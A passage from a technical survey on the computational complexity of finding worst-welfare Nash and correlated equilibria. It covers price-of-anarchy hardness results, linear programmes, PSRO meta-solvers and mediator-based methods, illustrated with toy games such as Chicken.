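If that assignment makes some clause false, neither player ever picks a literal from that clause, so a player could earn $n$ by switching to the clause's strategy. Therefore only assignments that make the whole formula true give equilibria, and each of these equilibria is worth $n-1$ to each player. For example, the formula "$x_1$ or not $x_2$, and not $x_1$ or $x_2$" is true when both variables are true or both are false. Its game has nine strategies per player and three equilibria, one for each of these two assignments and one at $f$.

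When $\varepsilon$ is small, the equilibria from satisfying assignments are the good ones, so deciding whether a good equilibrium exists is as hard as satisfiability. Conitzer and Sandholm also proved that, because $\varepsilon$ can be arbitrarily small, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the highest equilibrium welfare to within any factor unless P = NP, which would mean satisfiability can be solved in polynomial time. Gilboa and Zemel's construction didn't imply this, because once the payoffs in their game are shifted to be non-negative, the better equilibrium's payoffs are only slightly higher than the other's.

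Conitzer and Sandholm's welfare results all concern high welfare. When $\varepsilon$ is small, the worst equilibrium of their game is trivial to find, because it is always the one where both players choose $f$. But their proof works for any positive $\varepsilon$, so the same game also gives a result about low welfare. If $\varepsilon = K(n-1)$ for some $K > 1$, both players choosing $f$ is the best outcome, and any equilibrium that comes from a satisfying assignment is worse.

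| | Formula can be true | Formula can't be true |
|---|---|---|
| Best achievable welfare | $2K(n-1)$ | $2K(n-1)$ |
| Welfare of the worst Nash equilibrium | $2(n-1)$ | $2K(n-1)$ |
| Price of anarchy | $K$ | 1 |

A polynomial-time algorithm that could always distinguish a price of anarchy of 1 from a price of anarchy of one million could also be used to solve satisfiability. The worst equilibrium is therefore as hard to approximate as the best.

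Conitzer and Sandholm also show that counting a game's equilibria is at least as hard as counting a formula's satisfying assignments, so an analyst who has found many equilibria generally can't tell how many are left. Deciding whether any equilibrium uses a given strategy is NP-hard as well, so support enumeration has no quick general test for which strategies it can ignore.

### How much approximate equilibria help

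Allowing a small regret makes the search easier. With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, Lipton, Markakis and Mehta showed in 2003 that every two-agent game with $n$ strategies has an approximate equilibrium whose supports contain only about $\log n / \varepsilon^2$ strategies, where $\varepsilon$ is again the tolerance. Their proof draws strategies at random from each agent's mixture in an exact equilibrium and shows that playing the drawn strategies with equal weight gives nearly the same payoffs. Checking all such small supports takes about $n^{\log n/\varepsilon^2}$ steps. This running time is quasi-polynomial, meaning that it grows faster than any fixed power of $n$ but much more slowly than $2^n$. The same search can look for approximate equilibria with low or high welfare.

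Several researchers have asked whether a polynomial-time method could do as well, and most of their results concern equilibria with high welfare. Hazan and Krauthgamer showed that, for some small tolerance, finding an approximate equilibrium with nearly the best welfare is at least as hard as finding a hidden clique whose size is a fixed multiple of $\log n$ in a random network of $n$ points. A coin flip decides whether each pair of points in the network is linked, and then every pair within a small group, the clique, is secretly linked. Finding a clique of that size seems to be hard.

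Austrin, Braverman and Chlamtáč (2011), in *Inapproximability of NP-Complete Variants of Nash Equilibrium*, showed that this difficulty ends at a tolerance of 1/2. At any tolerance below that, finding an approximate equilibrium with nearly the best welfare is as hard as finding a hidden clique. At 1/2, a simple polynomial-time algorithm finds an approximate equilibrium whose welfare is at least that of the best exact equilibrium. In some such approximate equilibrium, one player uses a pure strategy, so the algorithm tries each pure strategy in turn and solves a linear programme for the other player. Neither the hardness result nor the algorithm covers equilibria with low welfare.

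In *Inapproximability Results for Approximate Nash Equilibria*, Deligkas, Fearnley and Savani (2016) study the problem of deciding whether a two-agent game has an approximate equilibrium whose total payoff is at most some value $v$. They prove that for any fixed tolerance below 1/8, this takes roughly $n^{\log n}$ steps, where $n$ is the number of strategies. For 1,000 strategies, $n^{\log_2 n}$ is about $10^{30}$. The proof assumes the exponential-time hypothesis, a conjecture that satisfiability takes exponential time even when every clause has only three literals.

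Their proof converts a question about high welfare into one about low welfare. They begin with a game in which it is hard to decide whether some approximate equilibrium pays each player 5/8 or whether all of them have a slightly lower total. They then give each player one new strategy:

- If both players use their new strategies, each earns 1.
- If only one does, that player earns $5/8 + \varepsilon$ and the other earns nothing.

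If the original game has the profile that gives each player 5/8, that profile is still an approximate equilibrium, because a player who switches to the new strategy gains exactly $\varepsilon$. If the original game has no such profile, then in every approximate equilibrium both players use their new strategies at least 6/7 of the time, and each earns more than 5/8. So an approximate equilibrium with a total payoff of at most 10/8 exists only if the original game has that profile. Adding the new strategies has the same effect as raising $\varepsilon$ in Conitzer and Sandholm's game, since it adds an outcome with higher payoffs, which makes the previously good profile the bad one.

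With many agents, the problem is harder still. *Computing Constrained Approximate Equilibria in Polymatrix Games* (Deligkas, Fearnley and Savani, 2017) studies games on a network, in which each agent picks one strategy, plays it against all its neighbours and adds up the payoffs. Deciding whether such a game has an approximate equilibrium with low total payoff is NP-complete for every tolerance $\varepsilon$ strictly between 0 and 1, even when each agent has at most three neighbours and four strategies. The result uses a slightly stricter definition of approximate equilibrium, in which every strategy an agent plays must be within $\varepsilon$ of the best response. On networks close to being trees, a quasi-polynomial method works if each agent has few strategies.

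A tolerance of 1/2 is also too loose for measuring the price of anarchy. Suppose one agent in the protocol game plays C and the other plays A with probability 3/8 and B with probability 5/8. Neither could gain more than 15/8 by switching, which is 0.375 on the scaled payoffs and within the tolerance, so the profile counts as an approximate equilibrium. But the agents never match, so they earn nothing and the price of anarchy is infinite.

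### A linear programme for the worst correlated equilibrium

Analysts can avoid most of these difficulties by letting agents coordinate through a mediator. The unknown is then a single joint distribution $\pi$ instead of a separate mixture for each agent, so no products of probabilities appear. For the worst correlated equilibrium, the linear programme is

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{minimise} \quad & \sum_s \pi(s)\,W(s) \\
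\text{subject to} \quad & \sum_s \pi(s) = 1, \qquad \pi(s) \ge 0 \ \text{ for every profile } s, \\
& \sum_{s_{-i}} \pi(s_i, s_{-i})\,\big[u_i(s_i', s_{-i}) - u_i(s_i, s_{-i})\big] \le 0 \ \text{ for all } i, s_i, s_i'.
\end{aligned}$$

To find the worst coarse correlated equilibrium, the analyst replaces the last line with the coarse condition, which requires that no agent gain by ignoring the mediator and always playing one fixed strategy.

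With $n$ agents and $m$ strategies each, there are $m^n$ variables, one for each entry in the payoff table. There are $nm(m-1)$ incentive constraints for correlated equilibrium and $nm$ for the coarse version. A solver therefore runs in time polynomial in the size of the table. The programme is fast enough to run repeatedly, for example as a meta-solver in PSRO.

For the protocol game, it has nine variables. Let $U = 5\pi_{AA} + 3\pi_{BB} + \pi_{CC}$ be each agent's expected payoff, so that welfare is $2U$. Let $q_A$, $q_B$ and $q_C$ be the total probabilities with which agent 2 plays each protocol. The coarse constraints for agent 1 are

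$$5q_A \le U, \qquad 3q_B \le U, \qquad q_C \le U.$$

Multiply them by 3/23, 5/23 and 15/23 and add them up. The weights sum to one, so the right-hand side is still $U$, and the left-hand side becomes

$$\tfrac{15}{23}\,(q_A + q_B + q_C) = \tfrac{15}{23}.$$

So $U \ge 15/23$, and welfare is at least 30/23. An agent can guarantee itself 15/23 by mixing its actions with these weights. The fully mixed Nash equilibrium has welfare 30/23, so it solves both versions of the programme.

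The fully mixed profile is the only solution of the correlated version, but the coarse version has others. For example, the mediator can make the mismatches AB, BC and CA slightly more likely and BA, CB and AC less likely by the same amount. Both agents' payoffs and how often each plays each protocol stay the same, so all the constraints still hold.

In many games, though, a mediator can do more harm than any Nash equilibrium. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and each either swerves or keeps going.

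| | Other swerves | Other keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| **Driver swerves** | 6 each | 2 for the driver, 7 for the other |
| **Driver keeps going** | 7 for the driver, 2 for the other | 0 each |

The worst Nash equilibria have one driver swerving and the other keeping going, for a total of 9. The linear programme finds a correlated equilibrium with a total of only 7.2. In it, the mediator tells both drivers to keep going with probability 1/5, only the first to swerve with probability 2/5, and only the second to swerve with probability 2/5. A driver told to keep going faces a one in three chance of a crash and expects to earn 14/3, the same as from swerving. A driver told to swerve knows that the other will keep going, so swerving avoids a crash. Since the best total is 12, the price of anarchy is 4/3 over Nash equilibria and 5/3 over correlated equilibria. It is also 5/3 over coarse correlated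 equilibria, because these are the same as correlated equilibria when each agent has two strategies.

The linear programme's solution is a lower bound on the welfare of the worst Nash equilibrium. An analyst can compute this bound first and stop the slower search as soon as a Nash equilibrium reaches it, as the fully mixed one does in the protocol game. In Chicken the search would have to continue, because no Nash equilibrium comes close to the bound of 7.2.

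### When there are too many agents for a table

With twenty agents and three strategies each, the programme has about 3.5 billion variables but only 120 incentive constraints, or 60 in the coarse version. A payoff table of that size is impractical to write down, but many games have a much shorter description. A traffic game can be described by a road map, the delay on each road and each driver's destination. An algorithm that is fast relative to the size of the full table may be far too slow relative to the size of the shorter description.

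A correlated equilibrium can be represented compactly, so size alone doesn't make the problem hard. *Exchangeable equilibria contradict exactness of the Papadimitriou-Roughgarden algorithm* (2010) describes one such representation, a mixture of a manageable number of profiles in which agents choose independently. Barman and Ligett (2015), in *Finding Any Nontrivial Coarse Correlated Equilibrium Is Hard*, point out that some optimal equilibrium uses only a small number of profiles because there are few constraints. The difficulty is finding those profiles among the $m^n$ possibilities.

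A solver could start with a few profiles and add others as needed. At each step, it would have to find the profile $s$ that minimises

$$W(s) + \sum_k y_k\, g_k(s),$$

where $g_k(s)$ is what an agent would gain from deviation $k$ at that profile, and $y_k \ge 0$ is the weight the solver currently gives to the corresponding constraint. In some classes of games, the structure makes this step easy. In general it is a search over all the profiles.

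Papadimitriou and Roughgarden showed in 2008 that finding the correlated equilibrium with the highest welfare is NP-hard in many compactly described games, including congestion games, although finding any correlated equilibrium takes only polynomial time in many of the same classes of games. Barman and Ligett proved that it is NP-hard to find a coarse correlated equilibrium with welfare even slightly above the worst. Their proof gives each agent an extra fallback action that guarantees a small payoff. Everyone choosing the fallback is then an equilibrium, and no coarse correlated equilibrium can have lower welfare, because an agent who expected less would switch to the fallback. A better equilibrium exists only if the original game has an outcome that is NP-hard to find.

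Both results concern high welfare, and in Barman and Ligett's game the worst equilibrium is already known. But a simple construction shows that finding the worst equilibrium is also NP-hard in general. Each variable in a logical formula is assigned an agent, which chooses true or false and always earns nothing. One more agent earns 1 plus $K$ times the number of false clauses. No agent can affect its own payoff, so every joint distribution is a correlated equilibrium. The lowest equilibrium welfare is 1 if the formula can be satisfied and at least $1 + K$ if it can't, so even a rough approximation would reveal whether the formula is satisfiable.

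Barman and Ligett note that their problem is no easier when the payoffs come from a black box that takes a profile and returns each agent's payoff. A simulator is such a black box, and its outputs are usually noisy. An analyst with a large simulated system therefore has to restrict the search to a payoff table small enough to solve, or rely on special structure in the game.

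## How can a search select the most harmful equilibrium within its reach?

An analyst using PSRO to look for harm can change the meta-solver, the component that picks the target for new strategies, to pick the lowest-welfare equilibrium in the current table.

### Joint PSRO with the sign reversed

In standard PSRO, the target is a separate mixture for each agent. Marris and colleagues proposed Joint PSRO, in which the target is a joint distribution $\pi$ over the profiles in the table. The meta-solver can then pick a correlated or coarse correlated equilibrium. The analyst can find the worst of these with a single linear programme, and so can recompute it in every round.

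For coarse correlated equilibria, the oracle trains one new strategy per agent, which solves

$$\max_{s_i'} \sum_s \pi(s)\,u_i(s_i', s_{-i}).$$

For correlated equilibria, the method trains a separate response to each recommendation the agent might receive. The number of strategies can therefore double every round, so in their experiments Marris and colleagues kept only the response with the largest gain for each agent.

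One of their meta-solvers selects an equilibrium with the highest total payoff, $W$. Replacing $W$ with $-W$ in its objective makes it select an equilibrium with the lowest total payoff. The equilibrium constraints don't involve $W$, so they stay the same.

The convergence proof for double oracle also applies here, because it doesn't depend on how the meta-solver chooses among the table's equilibria. Once the oracle finds nothing new, the table's equilibrium is also an equilibrium of the full game, and in a finite game the search must eventually reach this point.

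It assumes that the oracle computes every best response exactly. If the analyst skips some responses to save time, Marris and colleagues require the meta-solver to return the same target whenever the table is unchanged. Otherwise the search can alternate forever between two equilibria, each time training only the agent that cannot gain by deviating. The minimum-welfare programme can have several solutions, as its coarse version does in the protocol game, so it would need a fixed tie-breaking rule.

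Marris and colleagues tested meta-solvers that maximise welfare, spread probability evenly or pick equilibria at random, but none that minimises welfare. The case for using Joint PSRO to find harmful equilibria therefore rests on the proof.

### What the search can still miss

When minimum-welfare Joint PSRO stops, its target is an equilibrium of the full game and is at least as bad as any other equilibrium that uses only strategies in the final table. An equilibrium that uses other strategies may be worse. In the protocol game, a search that starts with A and B still never adds C, so it stops at a total payoff of 3.75, although the worst equilibrium has a total of 1.30. Marris and colleagues note that the initial strategies determine which equilibria the search can reach.

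The choice of target affects which strategies the oracle adds, but aiming at the worst equilibrium in the table is not always the best way to find a worse one. Two variants of the protocol game illustrate this. Both drop B, start with A and C in the table, and have one further strategy for the search to discover:

- **Strategy D** earns 2 against C, 0.5 against itself and nothing against A.
- **Strategy E** earns 6 against A and 0.1 against itself, but loses 1 against C.

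An agent playing A or C earns nothing against either of them. In the table's worst equilibrium, both agents play A with probability 1/6 and C with probability 5/6, and each earns 5/6. In its best equilibrium, both play A.

| Strategy to discover | Target | Does the search add it? | Lowest equilibrium total in the final table | Lowest in the full game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | Highest welfare | No | 1.67, a false equilibrium | 0.91 |
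| D | Lowest welfare | Yes | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| E | Highest welfare | Yes | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| E | Lowest welfare | No | 1.67 | 0.10 |

A search that targets the worst equilibrium finds D, because D exploits agents who are stuck on the poor protocol. The same search never adds E, which would earn only 1/6 against that equilibrium. E instead exploits agents who are cooperating well, and it destroys the good equilibrium.

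An analyst could alternate between the two targets, or use a random one. Marris and colleagues' random meta-solver draws a linear objective at random and picks an equilibrium that maximises it. They found that it explored much better than picking profiles or distributions at random without regard to equilibrium. They reported averages over five runs, whereas an analyst looking for harm would keep the worst equilibrium found across all runs.

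### Selecting by welfare, fairness or bargaining value

A search that targets high welfare does not always produce the table with the highest welfare. Wang and Wellman (2023), in *Regularization for Strategy Exploration in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, compared five meta-solvers in a game where two agents bargain over three items for up to ten rounds. One targets the coarse correlated equilibrium with the highest welfare. Another, which they introduced, runs replicator dynamics on the table but stops early, when the profile's regret falls below a threshold. They then computed five kinds of solution in each final table, including a Nash equilibrium and the coarse correlated equilibrium with the highest welfare.

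The tables built by stopping early gave the highest average welfare for all five kinds of solution, including the one the welfare-maximising meta-solver was targeting. Each average comes from only five runs, with standard deviations between 0.6 and 2.5, so small differences may be due to chance.

In experiments on a simplified form of poker, Wang and Wellman found that stopping early left some regret within the table but produced targets with much less regret in the full game than the table's exact equilibria had. Minimum-welfare targets may have high regret in the full game, because choosing the candidate with the lowest welfare tends to select false equilibria. Wang and Wellman did not test a version that selects harmful equilibria.

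Li, Lanctot and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search with Generative Models*, selected targets by bargaining value instead. The Nash bargaining solution maximises the product of the agents' gains over what each would get without a deal:

$$\max_{\pi} \prod_i \big(u_i(\pi) - d_i\big),$$

where $d_i$ is agent $i$'s payoff if negotiations fail. Some of their meta-solvers maximise this product over the table's correlated or coarse correlated equilibria, and one maximises it over all joint distributions.

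They tested these meta-solvers in Colored Trails, a board game in which two players each offer a trade to a third, who accepts one offer or neither. They scored each one by how far its outcomes were from the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes where nobody can gain without someone else losing. Five of the six best meta-solvers used the bargaining product. The best was the one that ignored the equilibrium constraints, so the result doesn't show that bargaining value is a good way to choose among equilibria.

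Reversing the sign is less straightforward here. Li and colleagues maximise the logarithm of the product, which is concave, so following its slope uphill leads to the overall maximum. Following the slope downhill can end at a corner that is only a local minimum. Total payoff doesn't have this problem because it is linear in the joint distribution.

Li and colleagues also had people negotiate with five of their agents for real money, in 547 games. Of the five, the agent selected for fairness produced the highest average payoff, 6.69 per negotiator, compared with 6.93 when people negotiated with each other. The two most competitive agents produced averages of 5.30 and 5.76. All three agents had trained against targets from the same family, equilibria that spread probability as evenly as possible. They differed in what they maximised while planning, which probably accounts for much of the gap,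 although the researchers had also picked them from more than a hundred candidates for their different styles. None of these experiments was designed to find low welfare.

### A mediator against a deviator

*Computing Optimal Equilibria and Mechanisms via Learning in Zero-Sum Extensive-Form Games* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2023) turns the choice of equilibrium into a two-player zero-sum game. A mediator recommends strategies to the agents, and a deviator looks for an agent who would gain by disobeying. The method handles any number of agents, including in sequential games where they act in turn and hold private information. It finds the equilibrium that maximises any linear objective the analyst gives the mediator, so the analyst can find the most harmful equilibrium by setting the objective to minus welfare.

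Let $\mu$ be the mediator's strategy and $W(\mu)$ the welfare when everyone obeys. Let $g_i(\mu, x_i)$ be what agent $i$ would gain by playing $x_i$ instead of obeying. The mediator's problem is

$$\max_{\mu}\; -W(\mu) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_{x_i} g_i(\mu, x_i) \le 0 \ \text{ for every agent } i.$$

A Lagrangian moves the constraints into the objective, charging the mediator a price $\lambda$ for each unit that an agent could gain:

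$$\max_{\mu}\; \min_{\lambda \ge 0,\; x}\; -W(\mu) - \lambda \sum_i g_i(\mu, x_i).$$

Zhang and colleagues prove that, for any fixed penalty weight above a finite threshold $\lambda^*$, the mediator's optimal strategies are exactly the equilibria that are best for its objective.

In the protocol game, the critical price is 1. If the price were set at 1/2 instead, the mediator could send one agent, chosen by coin flip, to C and the other to A or B, with probabilities 3/8 and 5/8. Welfare would be zero. Each agent could gain 15/16 by always playing A or always playing B, so the penalty would be 15/16. The total is less than 30/23, the welfare of the worst equilibrium, so the mediator would do better by breaking the constraints.

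When the agents' possible gains from deviating are given a weight of 1, welfare plus those gains is at least what the agents would earn from their best deviations. Each agent can guarantee itself 15/23, so this sum is never below 30/23. At any higher weight, the mediator reaches 30/23 only if no agent can gain by deviating, so it must choose a worst equilibrium.

To turn the Lagrangian into a game, Zhang and colleagues let chance decide, with equal probability, whether there is a deviator. If there is, chance picks one of the $n$ agents at random and the deviator plays on that agent's behalf. The mediator doesn't learn the result, and every other agent obeys. With minus welfare as the objective, the mediator's payoff is

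$$\begin{aligned}
\text{if nobody deviates:} \quad & 2(\lambda - 1)\textstyle\sum_i u_i, \\
\text{if agent } i \text{ deviates:} \quad & -2\lambda n\, u_i,
\end{aligned}$$

and the deviator receives the negative of this. On average, the payoff equals the Lagrangian. When $\lambda$ is above 1, the mediator earns more when obedient agents do well, which looks backwards for a harmful search. But agents accept a low payoff only if their alternatives are no better, so the mediator does harm mainly by making every deviation unattractive.

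Because the mediator's game is zero-sum, any equilibrium a solver finds in it gives a worst equilibrium of the original game.

The mediator can also recommend any strategy in the full game. In the protocol game, an exact solver has to include C in the mediator's recommendations, even if it starts with both agents on A. Searching the full game requires a simulator in which the mediator can direct every agent's choices. An analyst with only an estimated payoff table can use the same method, but it will find only the worst equilibrium in the table.

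### How fast the mediator learns

Zhang and colleagues solve the game with regret minimisation, in which both players repeatedly adjust their strategies based on past payoffs. After $T$ rounds, the mediator's average strategy is within about $T^{-1/4}$ of the set of optimal equilibria. A variant that predicts the next payoff from recent ones improves this to $T^{-1/2}$. Cutting the error to a tenth takes 10,000 times as many rounds at the slower rate and 100 times as many at the faster one. Zhang and colleagues also prove a rate of $T^{-1/4}$ for the mediator's latest strategy, so the analyst doesn't have to average over the whole run.

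They compared the learning method with linear programming on 23 instances of eight kinds of game, including poker, Battleship, liar's dice and a ridesharing game. The largest game tree had about 1.4 million nodes. Each method had an hour to get within 1% of the game's payoff range. Learning was usually faster, often by more than a factor of ten. In one poker instance, it found an optimal correlated equilibrium in 7 seconds, while linear programming took over 21 minutes. The comparison somewhat favours learning, because its times are the best over several settings of the algorithm.

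The main runs maximised total payoff, except in zero-sum games, where they maximised player 1's payoff. This is the same as minimising the other players' combined payoff, so the zero-sum runs searched for an equilibrium that was worst for those players as a group. Minimising total welfare follows directly from the mathematics, but the main runs did not test that objective.

### Why deep learning needs bounded games

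The critical price can be very large in some games. The payoffs in the mediator's game then cover a wide range, and a small error by the solver can outweigh the objective. Regret minimisation on small games can reach the necessary precision, but deep reinforcement learning usually can't.

Zhang and colleagues therefore offer a second method, which solves a sequence of games with bounded payoffs. Scale all payoffs to lie between 0 and 1, and define harm as $h(\mu) = 1 - W(\mu)/n$. For a threshold $\tau$, the new game asks whether any equilibrium has harm of at least $\tau$:

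$$\max_{\mu}\; \min_{\lambda,\; x}\; \lambda_0\big(h(\mu) - \tau\big) - \sum_i \lambda_i\, g_i(\mu, x_i).$$

Here $\lambda_0, \dots, \lambda_n$ are probabilities that sum to one. The deviator uses them to choose whether to object that harm falls short of $\tau$ or that some agent $i$ would gain by disobeying. If an equilibrium with harm of at least $\tau$ exists, the mediator can answer every objection and the game's value is zero. Otherwise the value is negative. All payoffs lie between −2 and 2.

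The analyst then runs a binary search on the harm threshold. In the protocol game, the worst equilibrium has harm of 20/23, or about 0.870. The answer is yes at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.75, no at 0.875, and yes at the next four midpoints. After these seven games, the analyst knows that harm at the worst equilibrium lies between 0.867 and 0.875, so each agent earns between 0.63 and 0.66 on average in the original units.

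If the solver's error is at most $\varepsilon$, the method returns an $\varepsilon$-approximate equilibrium whose harm is at most $2\varepsilon$ below the true maximum. Its harm can also exceed the true maximum, because approximate equilibria can be worse than exact ones. The Lagrangian limits this excess to the critical price times the sum of the agents' possible gains. If the critical price is high, even small possible gains could therefore make the price of anarchy look much worse than it is.

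Zhang and colleagues tested both methods on auctions with two bidders, using the seller's revenue as the objective. For a two-round auction, solving the single game by regret minimisation, with the price fixed at 25, gave nearly the same revenue as solving the bounded games with PSRO. PSRO failed on the single game because that game's payoffs ranged so widely. In a four-round auction too large for the tabular methods, PSRO with bounded games found a design with revenue of about 1.1, while no second-price auction earned more than 1. Zhang and colleagues caution that these values may not be exact, because the best responses were only approximate.

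PSRO can be slow even with exact best responses. *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* proves that for any meta-solver that uses only the table's payoffs, there are zero-sum games in which PSRO either never converges or converges only after adding every strategy. Moving the choice of equilibrium into a zero-sum game doesn't remove this worst case.

### Which equilibrium concepts stay hard

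In sequential games, the difficulty depends on when agents decide whether to obey and on what they tell the mediator.

| Equilibrium concept | How agents deal with the mediator | Finding an optimal one |
|---|---|---|
| Normal-form coarse correlated | Accept or refuse the whole plan before play begins | NP-hard |
| Extensive-form coarse correlated | Accept or refuse each recommendation before seeing it | NP-hard |
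| Extensive-form correlated | See each recommendation when they need it, then decide | NP-hard |
| Communication | Also report private information, and may lie | Polynomial time |
| Certification | Also report private information, but only what they can prove | Polynomial time |

These results measure running time relative to the size of the game tree, whereas the linear programme for the worst correlated equilibrium is fast relative to the size of the payoff table. A sequential game's payoff table has an entry for every combination of the players' complete plans, so it can be exponentially larger than the tree.

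The NP-hard cases are hard because the mediator's recommendation to one agent can't depend on information that only another agent has seen, so the mediator has to act as if it had forgotten that information. In communication and certification equilibria, the agents report to the mediator, which can remember and use everything they say.

The hardness also applies to finding the equilibrium with the lowest welfare. If it is hard to maximise the agents' total payoff $S$ in a game, adding an agent that has no choices and receives $-2S$ changes the total to $-S$. The equilibrium with the lowest total in the new game is then the one with the highest total in the old game. Zhang and colleagues' method still works for the NP-hard concepts, but each round of learning can take exponentially long in the worst case.

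### Worst for whom?

Optimising a single objective finds only one extreme of the set of equilibria. Zhang and colleagues suggest learning more about the set by maximising several objectives, such as one player's payoff. The game of Chicken, in which two drivers each swerve or keep going, shows what an analyst could miss by minimising only the total payoff.

| Objective to minimise | Worst correlated equilibrium | Driver 1's payoff | Driver 2's payoff | Total |
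|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total payoff | Crash 1/5 of the time; each driver swerves alone 2/5 of the time | 3.6 | 3.6 | 7.2 |
| Driver 1's payoff | Driver 1 always swerves and driver 2 never does | 2 | 7 | 9 |

The equilibrium with the lowest total gives both drivers the same payoff. The equilibrium that is worst for driver 1 has a higher total, but driver 1 gets little more than half of what it gets in the first. An analyst could also minimise a weighted total, but this would select the second equilibrium only if driver 1's payoff counted more than 2.125 times as much as driver 2's.

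To find the equilibrium with the lowest egalitarian welfare, the search must again run once per agent, this time using the linear programme or the mediator's game. Joint PSRO can use the same objectives, and its convergence proof holds for all of them.

### Agents that learn the optimal equilibrium themselves

Two papers from 2026 use no central solver. In *Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning in Stochastic Games via Single-bit Feedback* (Kiremitci, Donmez and Sayin, 2026), the agents find the equilibrium with the highest welfare by exchanging one-bit signals, without knowing the rules of the game or seeing each other's payoffs.

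Learning proceeds in phases:

1. Each agent picks a pure strategy at random and plays it for the whole phase, with occasional random actions.
2. From its own rewards, it estimates its payoff $U_i$ and the payoff of its best response.
3. If it could gain more than its tolerance by switching, it signals "discontent". Otherwise it signals "content" with probability $\xi^{\,w_i(C_i - f_i(U_i))}$, and "discontent" the rest of the time.
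4. If every agent signals "content", each adds one to its count for the strategy it has just played.

Here $\xi$ is a number between 0 and 1, $w_i$ is a positive weight, $f_i$ is an increasing function, and $C_i$ is large enough to keep the probability at or below 1. Welfare is the weighted sum of the $f_i(U_i)$. Because the agents randomise independently, their probabilities multiply and the exponents add up. With accurate estimates, all agents signal "content" at an equilibrium $s$ with probability

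$$\xi^{\,C - W(s)}, \qquad C = \sum_i w_i C_i,$$

and they never do so at a profile where some agent could gain more than its tolerance. Unanimous phases are therefore most common at the equilibrium with the highest welfare, and after exploring, each agent commits to the strategy with its highest count. If there is a unique best equilibrium, the total welfare lost over time grows only logarithmically, apart from a term due to the random actions.

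Kiremitci and colleagues require $f_i$ to be increasing, but the multiplication doesn't depend on that. An analyst who controls simulated agents could set $f_i(U_i) = -U_i$, so that agents signal "content" more often when they earn less. In the protocol game, with $\xi = 1/e$, $w_i = 1$ and $C_i = 0$, both agents would signal "content" 13.5% of the time when both play C, but only about 0.005% of the time when both play A. Both agents would play C in about 98% of unanimous phases. The paper tests only maximisation, so this harmful version is an inference from the formula.

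As a search tool, the method is also limited to pure strategies, so in the protocol game it would stop at C and miss the fully mixed equilibrium, which is worse. It explores by trying joint strategies uniformly at random. In simulations with three agents and 19,683 joint strategies, the agents came close to the best equilibrium's welfare, but the version that explores before committing used a million phases, or about 50 for each joint strategy. Sampling that thoroughly would be impractical in a large game.

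*Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning Over Dynamic Networks* (Kiremitci and Sayin, 2026) adapts the method to agents that can signal only to their neighbours, over links that sometimes fail. The agents pass on time-stamped tables of recent signals and use a majority vote over successive tables to decide whether everyone was content. The bound on lost welfare has the same form as before. This version is also designed only to reach high welfare, measured by the sum or the product of payoffs.

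## How can a search generate the strategies that harmful equilibria need?

PSRO's meta-solver can only select strategies already in the table, and an ordinary oracle never adds one like protocol C, which improves an agent's payoff only if both agents switch to it. To find such strategies, an oracle has to allow a somewhat lower payoff against the current target.

### Five things an oracle can maximise

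Wang and Wellman varied only the response objective in PSRO. Let $u_i$ and $u_j$ be the payoffs to the learner and its opponent when the learner plays a new strategy against the target, and let $\alpha$ be a weight between 0 and 1.

| Response objective | Quantity the oracle maximises |
|---|---|
| Original | $u_i$ |
| Nash product | $\alpha u_i + (1-\alpha)\,u_i u_j$ |
| Social welfare | $\alpha u_i + (1-\alpha)\,u_j$ |
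| Social equity | $\alpha u_i - (1-\alpha)\,\lvert u_i - u_j\rvert$ |
| Minimising opponent | $\alpha u_i - (1-\alpha)\,u_j$ |

At $\alpha = 1$ they all reduce to the original. The Nash-product objective equals $u_i\,[\alpha + (1-\alpha)u_j]$, so the learner's own payoff counts for more when the opponent is doing well. None of the five directly penalises the total payoff, but the last one covers that case. An agent that values its own payoff and pays a penalty for the total maximises

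$$\alpha u_i - (1-\alpha)(u_i + u_j) = (2\alpha - 1)\,u_i - (1-\alpha)\,u_j,$$

which, for $\alpha$ above 1/2, is the opponent-minimising objective with a different weight.

A strategy trained this way may not be a best response, but there is a limit to how far it can fall short. Write any of the modified objectives as $\alpha u_i + (1-\alpha)g$, where $g$ is the added term. If $s'$ maximises it and $b$ is the true best response, then $s'$ scores at least as high as $b$, and rearranging gives

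$$u_i(b) - u_i(s') \le \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\,\big[g(s') - g(b)\big].$$

If the target is a Nash equilibrium of the table and the search stops because $s'$ is already in the table, the target gives agent $i$ at least as high a payoff as $s'$ would. Agent $i$'s regret in the full game is therefore at most the right-hand side, which is at most a quarter of the range of $g$ when $\alpha = 0.8$. If $\alpha$ is below 1/2, the bound exceeds the whole range and guarantees very little.

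### The bargaining experiment

Wang and Wellman's main test was a two-player bargaining game over several types of items. Each player knows only its own valuations, a deal loses value with every round, and players who reach no deal receive fallback payoffs. The researchers averaged results over 15 random seeds. With a Nash equilibrium of the table as the target, the final tables had these equilibrium payoffs:

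| Response objective | Player 1 | Player 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.26 | 4.95 | 9.21 |
| Social equity | 5.56 | 5.83 | 11.39 |
| Social welfare | 9.24 | 3.44 | 12.68 |
| Nash product | 7.82 | 6.11 | 13.93 |

The Nash-product and social-welfare objectives also raised welfare with each of the other four meta-solvers that Wang and Wellman tried. The social-welfare total of 12.68 was higher than the total for any profile in the tables built with the original objective, so the gain doesn't depend on which equilibrium the researchers picked from those tables.

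The social-welfare objective worked best with $\alpha = 0.8$, although $\alpha = 0.5$ corresponds exactly to total welfare. It left player 2 with less than the original objective did, so its equilibrium is worse than the original one under egalitarian welfare, even though its total welfare is higher.

How well a meta-solver works depends on the oracle it is paired with. Stopping replicator dynamics early gave better targets than Nash equilibria under the original objective, but worse ones under the Nash product. A combination designed to find harm would therefore need its own test.

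Wang and Wellman checked whether the high-welfare equilibria from the Nash-product and social-welfare objectives were real by training new strategies to exploit them. They trained these strategies using a deep Q-network, a standard reinforcement-learning method, and found regrets of around 0.01, tiny compared with the payoffs and far below the general bound.

### When the opponent's loss becomes a goal

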